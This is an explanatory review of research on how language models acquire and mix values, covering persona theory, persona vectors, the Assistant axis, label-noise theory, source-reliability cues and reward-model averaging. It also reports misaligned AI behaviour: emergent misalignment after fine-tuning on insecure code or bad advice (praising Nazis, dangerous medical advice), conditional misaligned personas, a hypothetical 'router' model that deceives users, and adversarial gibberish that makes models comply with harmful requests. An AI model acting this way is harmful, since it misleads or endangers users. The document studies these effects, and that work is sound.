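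The company also lists what it calls complicating evidence. Assistants make mistakes that people would not, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of gibberish that can make a model comply with harmful requests, although no human character would be persuaded by them. Assistants can also contradict themselves within a few lines. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself.

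Anthropic attributes these cases to a model portraying its character badly, as an actor might when given inconsistent stage directions. On this account, the model in the arithmetic example may treat the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. This is possible, but a bias towards "no" regardless of the question's content looks more like an artifact of the question's format than a character trait.

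If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the persona theory and other behaviour counts as a persona performed poorly, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Emergent misalignment is an example. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had left a model's morals intact, someone could have explained that by personas too. A defender can reply that the code in those experiments contained gratuitous vulnerabilities, and that the theory requires only that the model behave maliciously more often than the original did. In other cases, it is harder to use personas to explain either possible result. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

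The blog post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona theory explains many observations, but says the company's list of rival hypotheses reads like free association. Predictions made in advance would be more convincing than explanations after the fact. The theory does make predictions about values. A model's opinions should come in the combinations that groups of authors hold, and clues about the author should shift many opinions at once. Researchers can check the first prediction by testing statistically whether a model's choices reflect several distinct rankings.

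### Traits and roles inside the network

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find a trait inside a model. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait, for example malice, and then its opposite. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers keep only the coherent ones that clearly express the requested trait or its opposite. They average the network's internal activity over each set of replies and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. The difference is the persona vector. To test whether the vector affects behaviour or merely accompanies it, researchers can add it to the network's activity while the model writes. If the vector affects behaviour, the trait should become stronger.

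Chen and colleagues worked with assistant models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to base models, which do not follow instructions. They described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text. They applied this method to 17 saved stages from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

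Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early stages still steered the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced the directions learned in pretraining. Some traits developed faster than others. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end. The vectors also kept changing after they became usable. The earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

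The pattern was broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, although its earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through training. In Apertus, evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

These traits are much simpler than value systems. A vector for malice does not contain a view on animal testing, assisted dying or gambling, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze only traits. A researcher can add a vector at any strength, or add several together. This mechanism doesn't require a model to be wholly one character or another, so it could allow blends as well as mixtures.

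In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They computed a vector for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The direction that accounted for the most variation was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The models' default Assistant was very close to the professional end.

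The researchers define the Assistant axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. The axis seems to build on something the model learned in pretraining. When they extracted it from assistants and applied it to the corresponding base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, sentences that began "My job is to" more often went on to describe supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The main directions among roles were almost identical in Gemma's base model and the assistant, but the base model was reading text that the assistant had written. This comparison shows that the base model distinguishes the same roles, but not that it would play them equally well.

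A conversation can move an assistant along the axis. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, and drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Persona inference predicts this, since the user's words are evidence about the kind of exchange taking place and who would take part in it.

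A role can be far from the Assistant without having bad values. Angels and demons were about equally far away, but the demon role led to more harmful replies. Replies near the Assistant end of the axis were rarely harmful, and harm became more likely with distance, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When the researchers limited how far the models' activity could move away from the Assistant along the axis, harmful replies to prompts that assign a malicious role fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on the ability tests they used.

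Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an "amalgamation of many character archetypes", which sounds more like a blend than one existing character. Their measurements cannot show whether its values are also averages, because a position between the roles of teacher and reviewer does not imply moral judgements halfway between those of two authors.

### Whether the simulator has preferences of its own

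Persona inference explains which character a model portrays, but not whether anything else in the model has goals. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the Assistant is a mask, and the network behind it has alien aims of its own and could drop the mask to pursue them. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates. Pretraining would then leave the model with no values beyond those of its mixture of characters, whereas on the shoggoth view it would also leave a separate set that need not match any author's.

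Anthropic also describes an intermediate "router" view, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest, so studying Alice's values would not reveal the deception.

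In one experiment that bears on these views, researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 got, and stopped just before the result. One task was a harmless probability problem, and the other asked for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so the Assistant was not speaking. It gave "heads", which led to the harmless task, a probability of 88%, and "tails" a probability of 1%. The bias toward the harmless task appeared across 50 variants, including those in which tails led to it. The base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probabilities.

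The post-trained model was therefore not a neutral predictor, since the odds of a fair coin don't depend on whether one outcome involves poison. Supporters of the shoggoth view can take the result as evidence of a preference in the network itself, while supporters of the operating system view can answer that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters. The base model's result is more informative about pretraining, and it shows no sign of a preference that applies whoever is speaking. However, a test with coin flips could easily miss subtler preferences.

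Outside the chat format, even post-trained models mostly behave like document predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. Anthropic counts this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, but expects that much larger amounts of post-training could create goals that belong to no persona. Post-training also seems necessary to bring out some values already in the model. Minder and colleagues found that the values they had written into a persona during pretraining made little difference to behaviour until post-training.

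### Characters that contradict themselves

If a model infers an author from context, a self-contradictory description should fit poorly, because few authors match it. *The Artificial Self* (2026) tested how models respond to such descriptions. Each model received a description of its own identity, for example that it is its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and then rated how much it would like to switch to alternatives. One alternative was a version of the weights identity with contradictory statements mixed in, and models consistently rated it lowest. The proposed explanation was that a coherent identity is easier to predict text from.

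However, the contradictory description was the only one of its type on the list, and the list also included its coherent version. Both conditions could have favored the coherent version. A follow-up experiment removed them by using contradictory versions of six identities and never showing a model both versions of the same identity. Across five models and 4,200 trials, every coherent identity still received a higher average rating than its contradictory version.

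The result changed when the model started with a contradictory identity. In 36 of 48 combinations of starting identity and alternatives, the models that held such an identity gave it the highest average rating. This was mostly due to GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which always preferred the identity they already had. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed them but sometimes kept the identity anyway, arguing that the tensions were productive or that it could ignore the planted sentences.

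A model's preference for coherence competes with its tendency to continue whatever character the context has established. These ratings concern descriptions of what a model is, so extending them to moral values is an inference. If it holds, a model could prefer coherent values when comparing several options and still defend an incoherent set its prompt assigned.

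## Random errors, consistent errors and memorised noise

Much of the error on the web isn't tied to any particular persona. People misremember, mistype and lose their temper, and a model trained on their text learns from these lapses as well as from their considered views. Statisticians call wrong answers in training data label noise, and they have worked out when such errors cancel out and how much extra data that takes.

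### When wrong answers cancel out

Suppose a question has K possible answers, only one of them correct, and a share α of the training examples give a wrong answer. If the errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, the correct answer has a share of 1 − α and each wrong answer has a share of α/(K − 1). The correct answer is the commonest as long as

1 − α > α/(K − 1), or equivalently α < (K − 1)/K

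If there are ten possible answers and errors are spread evenly among the nine wrong ones, the correct answer is the most common as long as the error rate is below 90%. At an error rate of 80%, the correct answer appears in 20% of the examples and each wrong answer in 8.9%. But if everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, the correct answer is the most common only while the error rate is below 50%, however many other answers are possible.

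Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that the accuracy of certain neural networks approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows, without any special treatment of the noise, if errors are evenly spread and their rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. In experiments with ten classes of images, accuracy fell very slowly until the error rate came close to 90%. When every wrong label was instead the next class in a fixed order, so that all errors about a class agreed, the limit was an error rate of 50%.

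The proof concerns which answer is most probable, but an ideal next-token model also reproduces the errors in its training data. If 80% of the answers in that data were wrong, with the errors spread evenly among the possible wrong answers, greedy decoding would always be right but sampling at a temperature of 1 would be wrong four times out of five.

### How much data the noise costs

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out the price for yes-or-no questions. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed contraband or caught an innocent traveller. Each record is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with the records at a rate of

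d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

A perfect rule disagrees with the records at a rate of η, because that fraction of them is wrong. As long as η is below 1/2, a better rule still disagrees with them less often than a worse one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason a learner can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements.

The noise does shrink the gaps between rules. A perfect rule and a rule with an error rate of ε differ by only ε(1 − 2η) in their disagreement with the records. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². For N candidate rules and a permitted failure probability of δ, a sufficient number of examples is

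m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives:

| Share of wrong records | Data needed, relative to no noise | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 580 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 900 |
| 25% | 4 | 2,300 |
| 40% | 25 | 14,400 |
| 45% | 100 | 57,600 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 1.4 million |

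No learning algorithm can avoid this growth in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, even for learners that receive their examples as quantum states.

All of this assumes that errors occur independently; deliberate corruption does far more damage. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li, who let an adversary choose some of the examples as well as their labels. For a very wide class of problems, no learner can then succeed if the adversary's share of the examples is as large as the learner's target error rate. With enough data, a learner aiming for 95% accuracy can succeed when 40% of the labels are randomly wrong, but not when an adversary chooses 5% of the examples.

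### Networks memorise noise and still learn

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can memorise training sets whose labels are entirely random. A large network can therefore store individual mistakes, but this does not necessarily prevent it from learning from careless text.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks can learn a great deal even when most labels are wrong. The researchers took images of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. About 11% of the labels were correct, compared with 10% by chance. A network designed for images still recognised more than 90% of new digits, while the simplest network they tried recognised 40%. On a harder set of photographs, with ten randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, the best network classified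 85% correctly.

They also tested making some wrong labels more likely than others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Performance stayed about the same until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

The proposed explanation is that random labels push the network in conflicting directions during training and roughly cancel, leaving a small but consistent push from the correct labels. This cancellation requires many examples. With ten random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct examples to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. Including the noisy examples, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 to 1/51, so if the data needed varies with the inverse square of that lead, it should rise by a factor of about 21.

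Wrong labels did the most harm on the kind of image the network was meant to learn. Random labels on photographs of other subjects did about half as much harm, and random labels on meaningless static did almost none. By analogy, keyword spam should distort a model's moral answers less than careless moral judgements do, although it can still take up some of the model's capacity.

Random errors also cancel out only if the training text contains enough other answers to similar questions. If it contains a single careless answer to an obscure question, a network that can memorise noise may store that answer.

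### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested the same question on text instead of image labels. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, the errors were random, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. A model that memorised both solutions, or merely reproduced their frequencies, would give the correct one 50% of the probability.

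The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second figure was 49.3% when the comparison was limited to solutions of equal length. Length matters because shorter strings tend to get more probability, and the false solutions were slightly shorter. The models did not favor the correct solution over one produced by these false rules at any size.

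The advantage over random errors is modest, and on these problems it appeared only in the largest model. Models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters gave the correct solution 19%, 32% and 44% of the probability. These figures are low partly because small models put probability on wrong answers they never saw. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second collection, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the advantage appeared from 12 million parameters upward and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

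The advantage remained when there were more errors. With two random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies would give the correct one 33%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 45%. With four errors, the figures were 20% and 36%.

When the false rule was consistent, the model's preference depended on how much of the training text followed that rule. The smallest model favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions in its training text were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favored the original in 46% to 49% of pairs.

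When generating answers with greedy decoding, the largest model solved 53% of new problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with consistent errors.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the effect

Earlier work on contradictory data usually compared the correct answer with one incorrect answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong answers. The correct answer is ten times as likely as each wrong one, so it wins every comparison, but only because the errors are split among many answers, not because the model prefers the truth. When the model samples an answer, it is still wrong half the time.

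To avoid this, Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the combined probability of that solution and every error his program could have produced. The result depends heavily on the measure. This one gives 59.0% on the 86-million-parameter models. On the same models, comparing the correct solution with only the error that appeared in training gives 77.6%, and counting how often the correct solution has the better average score per token in that comparison gives 87.4%.

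An earlier version of the paper relied on such comparisons, and Krestnikov has withdrawn three of its claims. The first was that models reject a false system more strongly the more information it takes to describe it. The main evidence came from an experiment that replaced one false rule with several and picked one of them at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. A second experiment used a single rule that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. When all the possible errors were counted, the share again did not rise with complexity.

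The second withdrawn claim was that models actively favor simple falsehoods over the truth. Length caused this apparent preference. The third withdrawn claim was that models of every size favor the correct answer over random errors.

The word "compression" in the title refers to the theory behind the first claim. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, so unrelated errors should be harder for a model to compress than a compact false theory. Krestnikov now treats this theory as motivation for the experiments, because neither of the tests designed to confirm it did.

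### What makes an error hard to reject

A better-controlled experiment varied how the wrong answers in the training text were chosen. Each multiplication problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the scoring always included all of them. In one condition, a program picked the wrong answer at random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct product, a pattern a model can learn. In further conditions, the choice depended on two digits, three digits or all the numbers in the problem, which made the pattern progressively harder to learn. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems that were not in the training text.

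| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share of probability |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the training text | 96.4–99.0% |

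The correct answer had an advantage only when the models could not predict the error from the problem. When the pattern depended on one digit, the correct answer's share fell below one half at every size.

That fall is hard to interpret. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern predicted. The remaining false probability was spread over other wrong answers, so the models may have become less sure of the correct product without adopting the false system. The texts with random errors also contained different problems from the texts with learnable errors, and the two sets may not have been equally easy to learn.

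The models did favour the correct solution over one consistent false rule, which added the same fixed amount to the first product in each problem and left the remaining steps correct. With lengths matched, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation. Perhaps the correct steps that follow help the model rule out the false product, but nobody has tested this. Another experiment, in which other tasks in the text checked the results of a false rule, points in a similar direction. The checks raised the correct answer's win rate in the smallest model from 47% to 71%, though Krestnikov did not measure the full share of probability in that case.

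Given these findings, the consistency of a falsehood only imperfectly predicts whether a model learns it. The models studied were also far smaller than commercial ones and were trained almost entirely on formal mathematics.

### Cues that a source is reliable

A model could also limit the effect of errors in web text by learning which sources are wrong more often than others and absorbing less from them.

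*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports a small effect of this type. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking each alias to a name, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, the first for statements that agreed with the answers and the second for statements that contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on tagged statements about new aliases, without any questions. The model later answered questions about these people better when their statements had carried the first tag.

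The second round of training did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, so the first round had changed how the model learned. When the first tag was reliable 95% of the time, the model even absorbed false statements with that tag more than true statements with the second tag.

The effect appeared in several families of models. In Pythia, the family used for the main experiment, it became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It remains unclear why the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the bad source without learning to credit the good one. But in a version that combined both rounds of training, it did better on statements with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

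Real documents rarely carry such tags, but they do have a style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles and trained LLaMA 2 7B on them. The trained model gave the newspaper version of a fact more probability than the novel version 64% of the time, and more than the social media version 61% of the time. It favored correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones 60% of the time. It favored neither newspapers nor scientific reports over the other. The model favored the newspaper version over the novel version even when the test sentences were written like a novel.

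Li and colleagues propose that models favor styles whose content usually agrees with the rest of the training text. They attributed statements to two groups of invented newspapers and added unattributed biographies that mostly supported one group. The model then favored that group's claims about other people, for whom it had no supporting evidence. Additional text also changed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style. The preference disappeared when the text supported both equally and reversed when nine-tenths of it supported the novels. These experiments further trained a finished model, so they suggest how such preferences could arise in pretraining but don't show that they do.

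Phrasing also affects whether models accept a claim in a prompt. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 18 models with false statements phrased in 19 ways. Models were more likely to go along with a falsehood when it had a formal tone, an appeal to authority or an instruction such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Hedged statements and reports of somebody's belief were less persuasive. Base models followed the false statements more than their post-trained counterparts.

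A model that can identify a poor source may still repeat what it says. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave assistants a question whose answer appeared only in an unreliable document, such as a piece of fan fiction, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. OpenAI's o3 repeated the unreliable answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at this task, did so between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the source. When asked, all the assistants could say which sources were better. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When an encyclopedia contradicted the anonymous forum 4chan, o3 failed to give the encyclopedia's answer only 1.3% of the time.

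Assistants have improved a great deal since 2025, and the test concerns documents in a prompt, not training text. It still shows that an assistant can have knowledge of a source's quality without using it in its answers.

### From facts to values

Every result so far depends on the researchers knowing the correct answer in advance. Moral disagreements have no agreed correct answer, so calling a moral judgement "noise" means nothing until we specify what it departs from.

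Suppose a woman who has just lost her dog writes that everybody who works in an animal laboratory belongs in prison. If she normally disapproves of animal testing only mildly, the comment is an error relative to her own settled view. Relative to animal-rights campaigners' opinions, it may be a slight exaggeration. In a count of public opinion, it is one more opinion against animal testing. Whether it is morally correct depends on the moral theory used to judge it.

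An author's settled view is the most useful reference point for studying what pretraining does, because using it doesn't require deciding who is right. Individual outbursts that depart from it should partly cancel out. One person exaggerates about laboratories and another about hunters, and few of these exaggerations form a pattern that carries over to new questions.

Errors caused by anger are likely to cancel out only partly, for two reasons. First, an ideal model produces outbursts as often as the group it imitates. Second, anger usually pushes judgements in one direction. Suppose a group's settled rating of animal testing is 3 out of 10, but its members write 0 in a fifth of their comments because they are angry. The most common rating is still 3, but the mean falls to 2.4. More data would allow a more precise estimate of this bias but would not remove it.

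Unlike random errors, rival moralities are consistent. A model can learn to predict the answers of someone who always asks which option causes less suffering, and those of someone who holds that animals must never be used as tools. Krestnikov's results suggest that training would not filter out either view, and that their relative weight would depend on how much each side writes. Those results concern algebra, so extending them to ethics is an inference. If it holds, careless text should blur each morality a little, but the model should still learn a mixture of the two and be able to use clues about the author to tell them apart.

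Much more data would be needed if the majority view were taken as the correct answer and the minority view as an error. Of the Americans in Gallup's poll who had a view on animal testing, 48.4% were in the minority. That error rate is so close to one half that Angluin and Laird's formula requires about 960 times as much data as it would without noise. All that data would go towards finding which of two nearly equal camps is slightly larger, and the answer would discard the other camp's views.

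In the mathematical experiments, correct solutions did better than random errors but had no general advantage over errors that followed a learnable rule, so the results do not show that training favors truth. Nobody has run this experiment with moral text, but in ethics the corresponding advantage might go to whichever view is easiest to predict from the question. A rigid code that condemns every use of animals is easier to predict than the judgements of a thoughtful person who weighs the disease, the species and the alternatives in each case. A model that misses those considerations would treat the judgements like random errors. If so, training could favor dogmatism over careful judgement, at least where the careful judgements are brief and give no reasons.

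Source cues may also be less reliable for values than for facts. Agreement among many sources is decent evidence for a factual claim, because a factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. For values, agreement may show only that a view is popular among people who publish a lot. If the preference for formal style extends to moral claims, a model would learn more from editorials and official reports than from forum posts. That would reduce the influence of misspelled abuse, but it would also give a well-written defence of cruelty more weight than a badly written appeal for kindness.

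### What would count as a noise-fitted value

A model could consistently judge experiments on hamsters to be worse than the same experiments on gerbils, even though the people who wrote its training text see no moral difference between the two species. This could happen if the few pages about hamsters happened to come from campaigners and the few about gerbils from laboratories. The model's judgement would then look like a moral principle but would be the result of a sampling accident.

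A pattern like this would count as a noise-fitted value only if it survived rewording and a change in the order of the options. It must also not be a view that any group of authors holds, or an average or mixture of their views. Finally, it must depend on accidental features of the text, which researchers could check by training a second model on a fresh sample of writing by the same authors. A value the authors hold should appear again, while a preference for gerbils should vanish or reverse about as often as it returns.

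Training a second model on the same text from a different random starting point would not be enough to rule out an accident in the text, because the same accident would still be there. Swapping the words "hamster" and "gerbil" before training could show that those pages caused the preference, but not that the preference was accidental, because a view that the writers sincerely held would also flip.

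None of the experiments on noise described above shows a network learning a value from noise. Their networks classified images, solved equations or learned facts about people, and none had to choose between moral options. The results still make such values plausible, since a network that can memorise random labels could presumably memorise random moral verdicts. These values are most likely to appear in comparisons that few people have written about, where a handful of pages can determine the model's answer.

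Erratic moral choices alone would not establish the case, since a mixture of personas can produce them too.

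## How post-training selects among values and averages them

Most people use assistants that have been post-trained, and post-training can change the base model's mixture of values in two ways. Selection makes the model write as one persona more often, while the others remain in the network. Averaging combines the judgements of people who disagree into one score and trains the model to produce whatever scores highest.

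Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations. This stage mostly selects among values, since the examples show how one character behaves. Preference optimisation normally follows. It trains the model on comparisons between replies and introduces averaging.

### Fitting one reward to people who disagree

Developers often use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score u. The standard method assumes that annotators prefer reply a to reply b with probability

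P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a)))

and finds the scores that best predict the comparisons. This formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores. But annotators also disagree because they have different values, and the reward model does not know who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that if data is unlimited and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. This voting rule orders options by their average share of wins against the others.

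Suppose annotators compare three replies to a question about animal testing. Reply A condemns the practice, B sets out both sides and C defends it. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (condemns) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (both sides) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
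| C (defends) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Although 60% of annotators prefer A to B, B gets the highest score because the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. B scores 0.31 above A, and A scores 1.24 above C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

If the annotators never saw C, A would beat B by 0.6 to 0.4. Including C therefore changes the winner from A to B, even though nobody ranks C first. B wins because no annotator ranks it last, so a reply with more extreme content but the same rankings would also have won. Preference learning averages win rates, which often, but not always, favors a compromise.

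Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who need it would benefit greatly. A reward model trained on their comparisons favors answers that omit the grant. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The reward model's ranking does match the average benefit if the hidden differences act as the same random noise on every option, so annotators' careless mistakes distort the ranking less than real disagreement does.

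The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then gave reward models prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

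Reward models can avoid averaging, at least in part. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each reply, with a wider range where annotators disagree. Ranking replies by the low end of this range cut one model's preference for harmful replies from 32% to 13% without making it less accurate at judging helpfulness.

### From a mixture to a narrow set of answers

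A reward model only scores replies. Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training. The new probability of reply y is proportional to

(old probability of y) × e^(β·u(y))

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model gives A, B and C a third each, the scores above raise B's share to 51% when β is 1, 82% when β is 5 and 95% when β is 10. The mixture has almost disappeared, and the surviving answer is one that most annotators liked less than A.

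Real assistants show some narrowing of values. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) tests models on situations in which two social roles make conflicting demands. Less heavily tuned models gave reasons based on a broader range of values, including achievement and conformity. Heavier tuning narrowed the range to benevolence, security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). The base model of OLMo 2 already put universalism first in 84% of the situations about society. Power, stimulation and hedonism were missing at every stage, so post-training cannot have caused all of the narrowing.

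Post-training does not always narrow a model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) estimated how many distinct rankings each of seven post-trained models used when choosing whom a runaway car should kill. The estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents. Gemma 4 used about three rankings when judging jokes, so the same post-training can leave a model with uniform preferences on one subject and varied preferences on another.

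### Insecure code and the personas it brings out

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of training that accidentally selects a persona. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code that the user hadn't requested and wasn't warned about. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions selected for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

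The most informative control kept the code identical but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's persona selection model can explain this result, because supplying bad code on request is little evidence of the Assistant's character. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found a corresponding difference inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Examples from the two datasets often pushed the network's weights in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the replies were the same.

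Later work by some of the original researchers found that the control models can also give misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and confirmed that it behaved well on the standard questions. When they added a note that the question was for teaching materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

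They saw the same pattern after mixing harmful examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when the context resembles the training examples. Adding good examples reduced the bad persona's weight in most contexts without removing it.

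Emergent misalignment from insecure code is also less common than early reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest instruction-tuned ones, showed it in both training runs. It typically appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task, so stopping training early usually prevented it. Harmful advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller open models on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. All four became misaligned, at rates of 17% to 35%.

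### A change of persona or a shared direction

If training on bad code makes a model behave worse in general, the network must somehow link code to other conduct. Training might select a persona who writes bad code and also behaves badly elsewhere. Or the network might represent good and bad conduct along a single internal direction, and training might shift all of the model's behavior toward the bad end. Such a direction would be a coherent representation of value, learned from text by people who disagreed.

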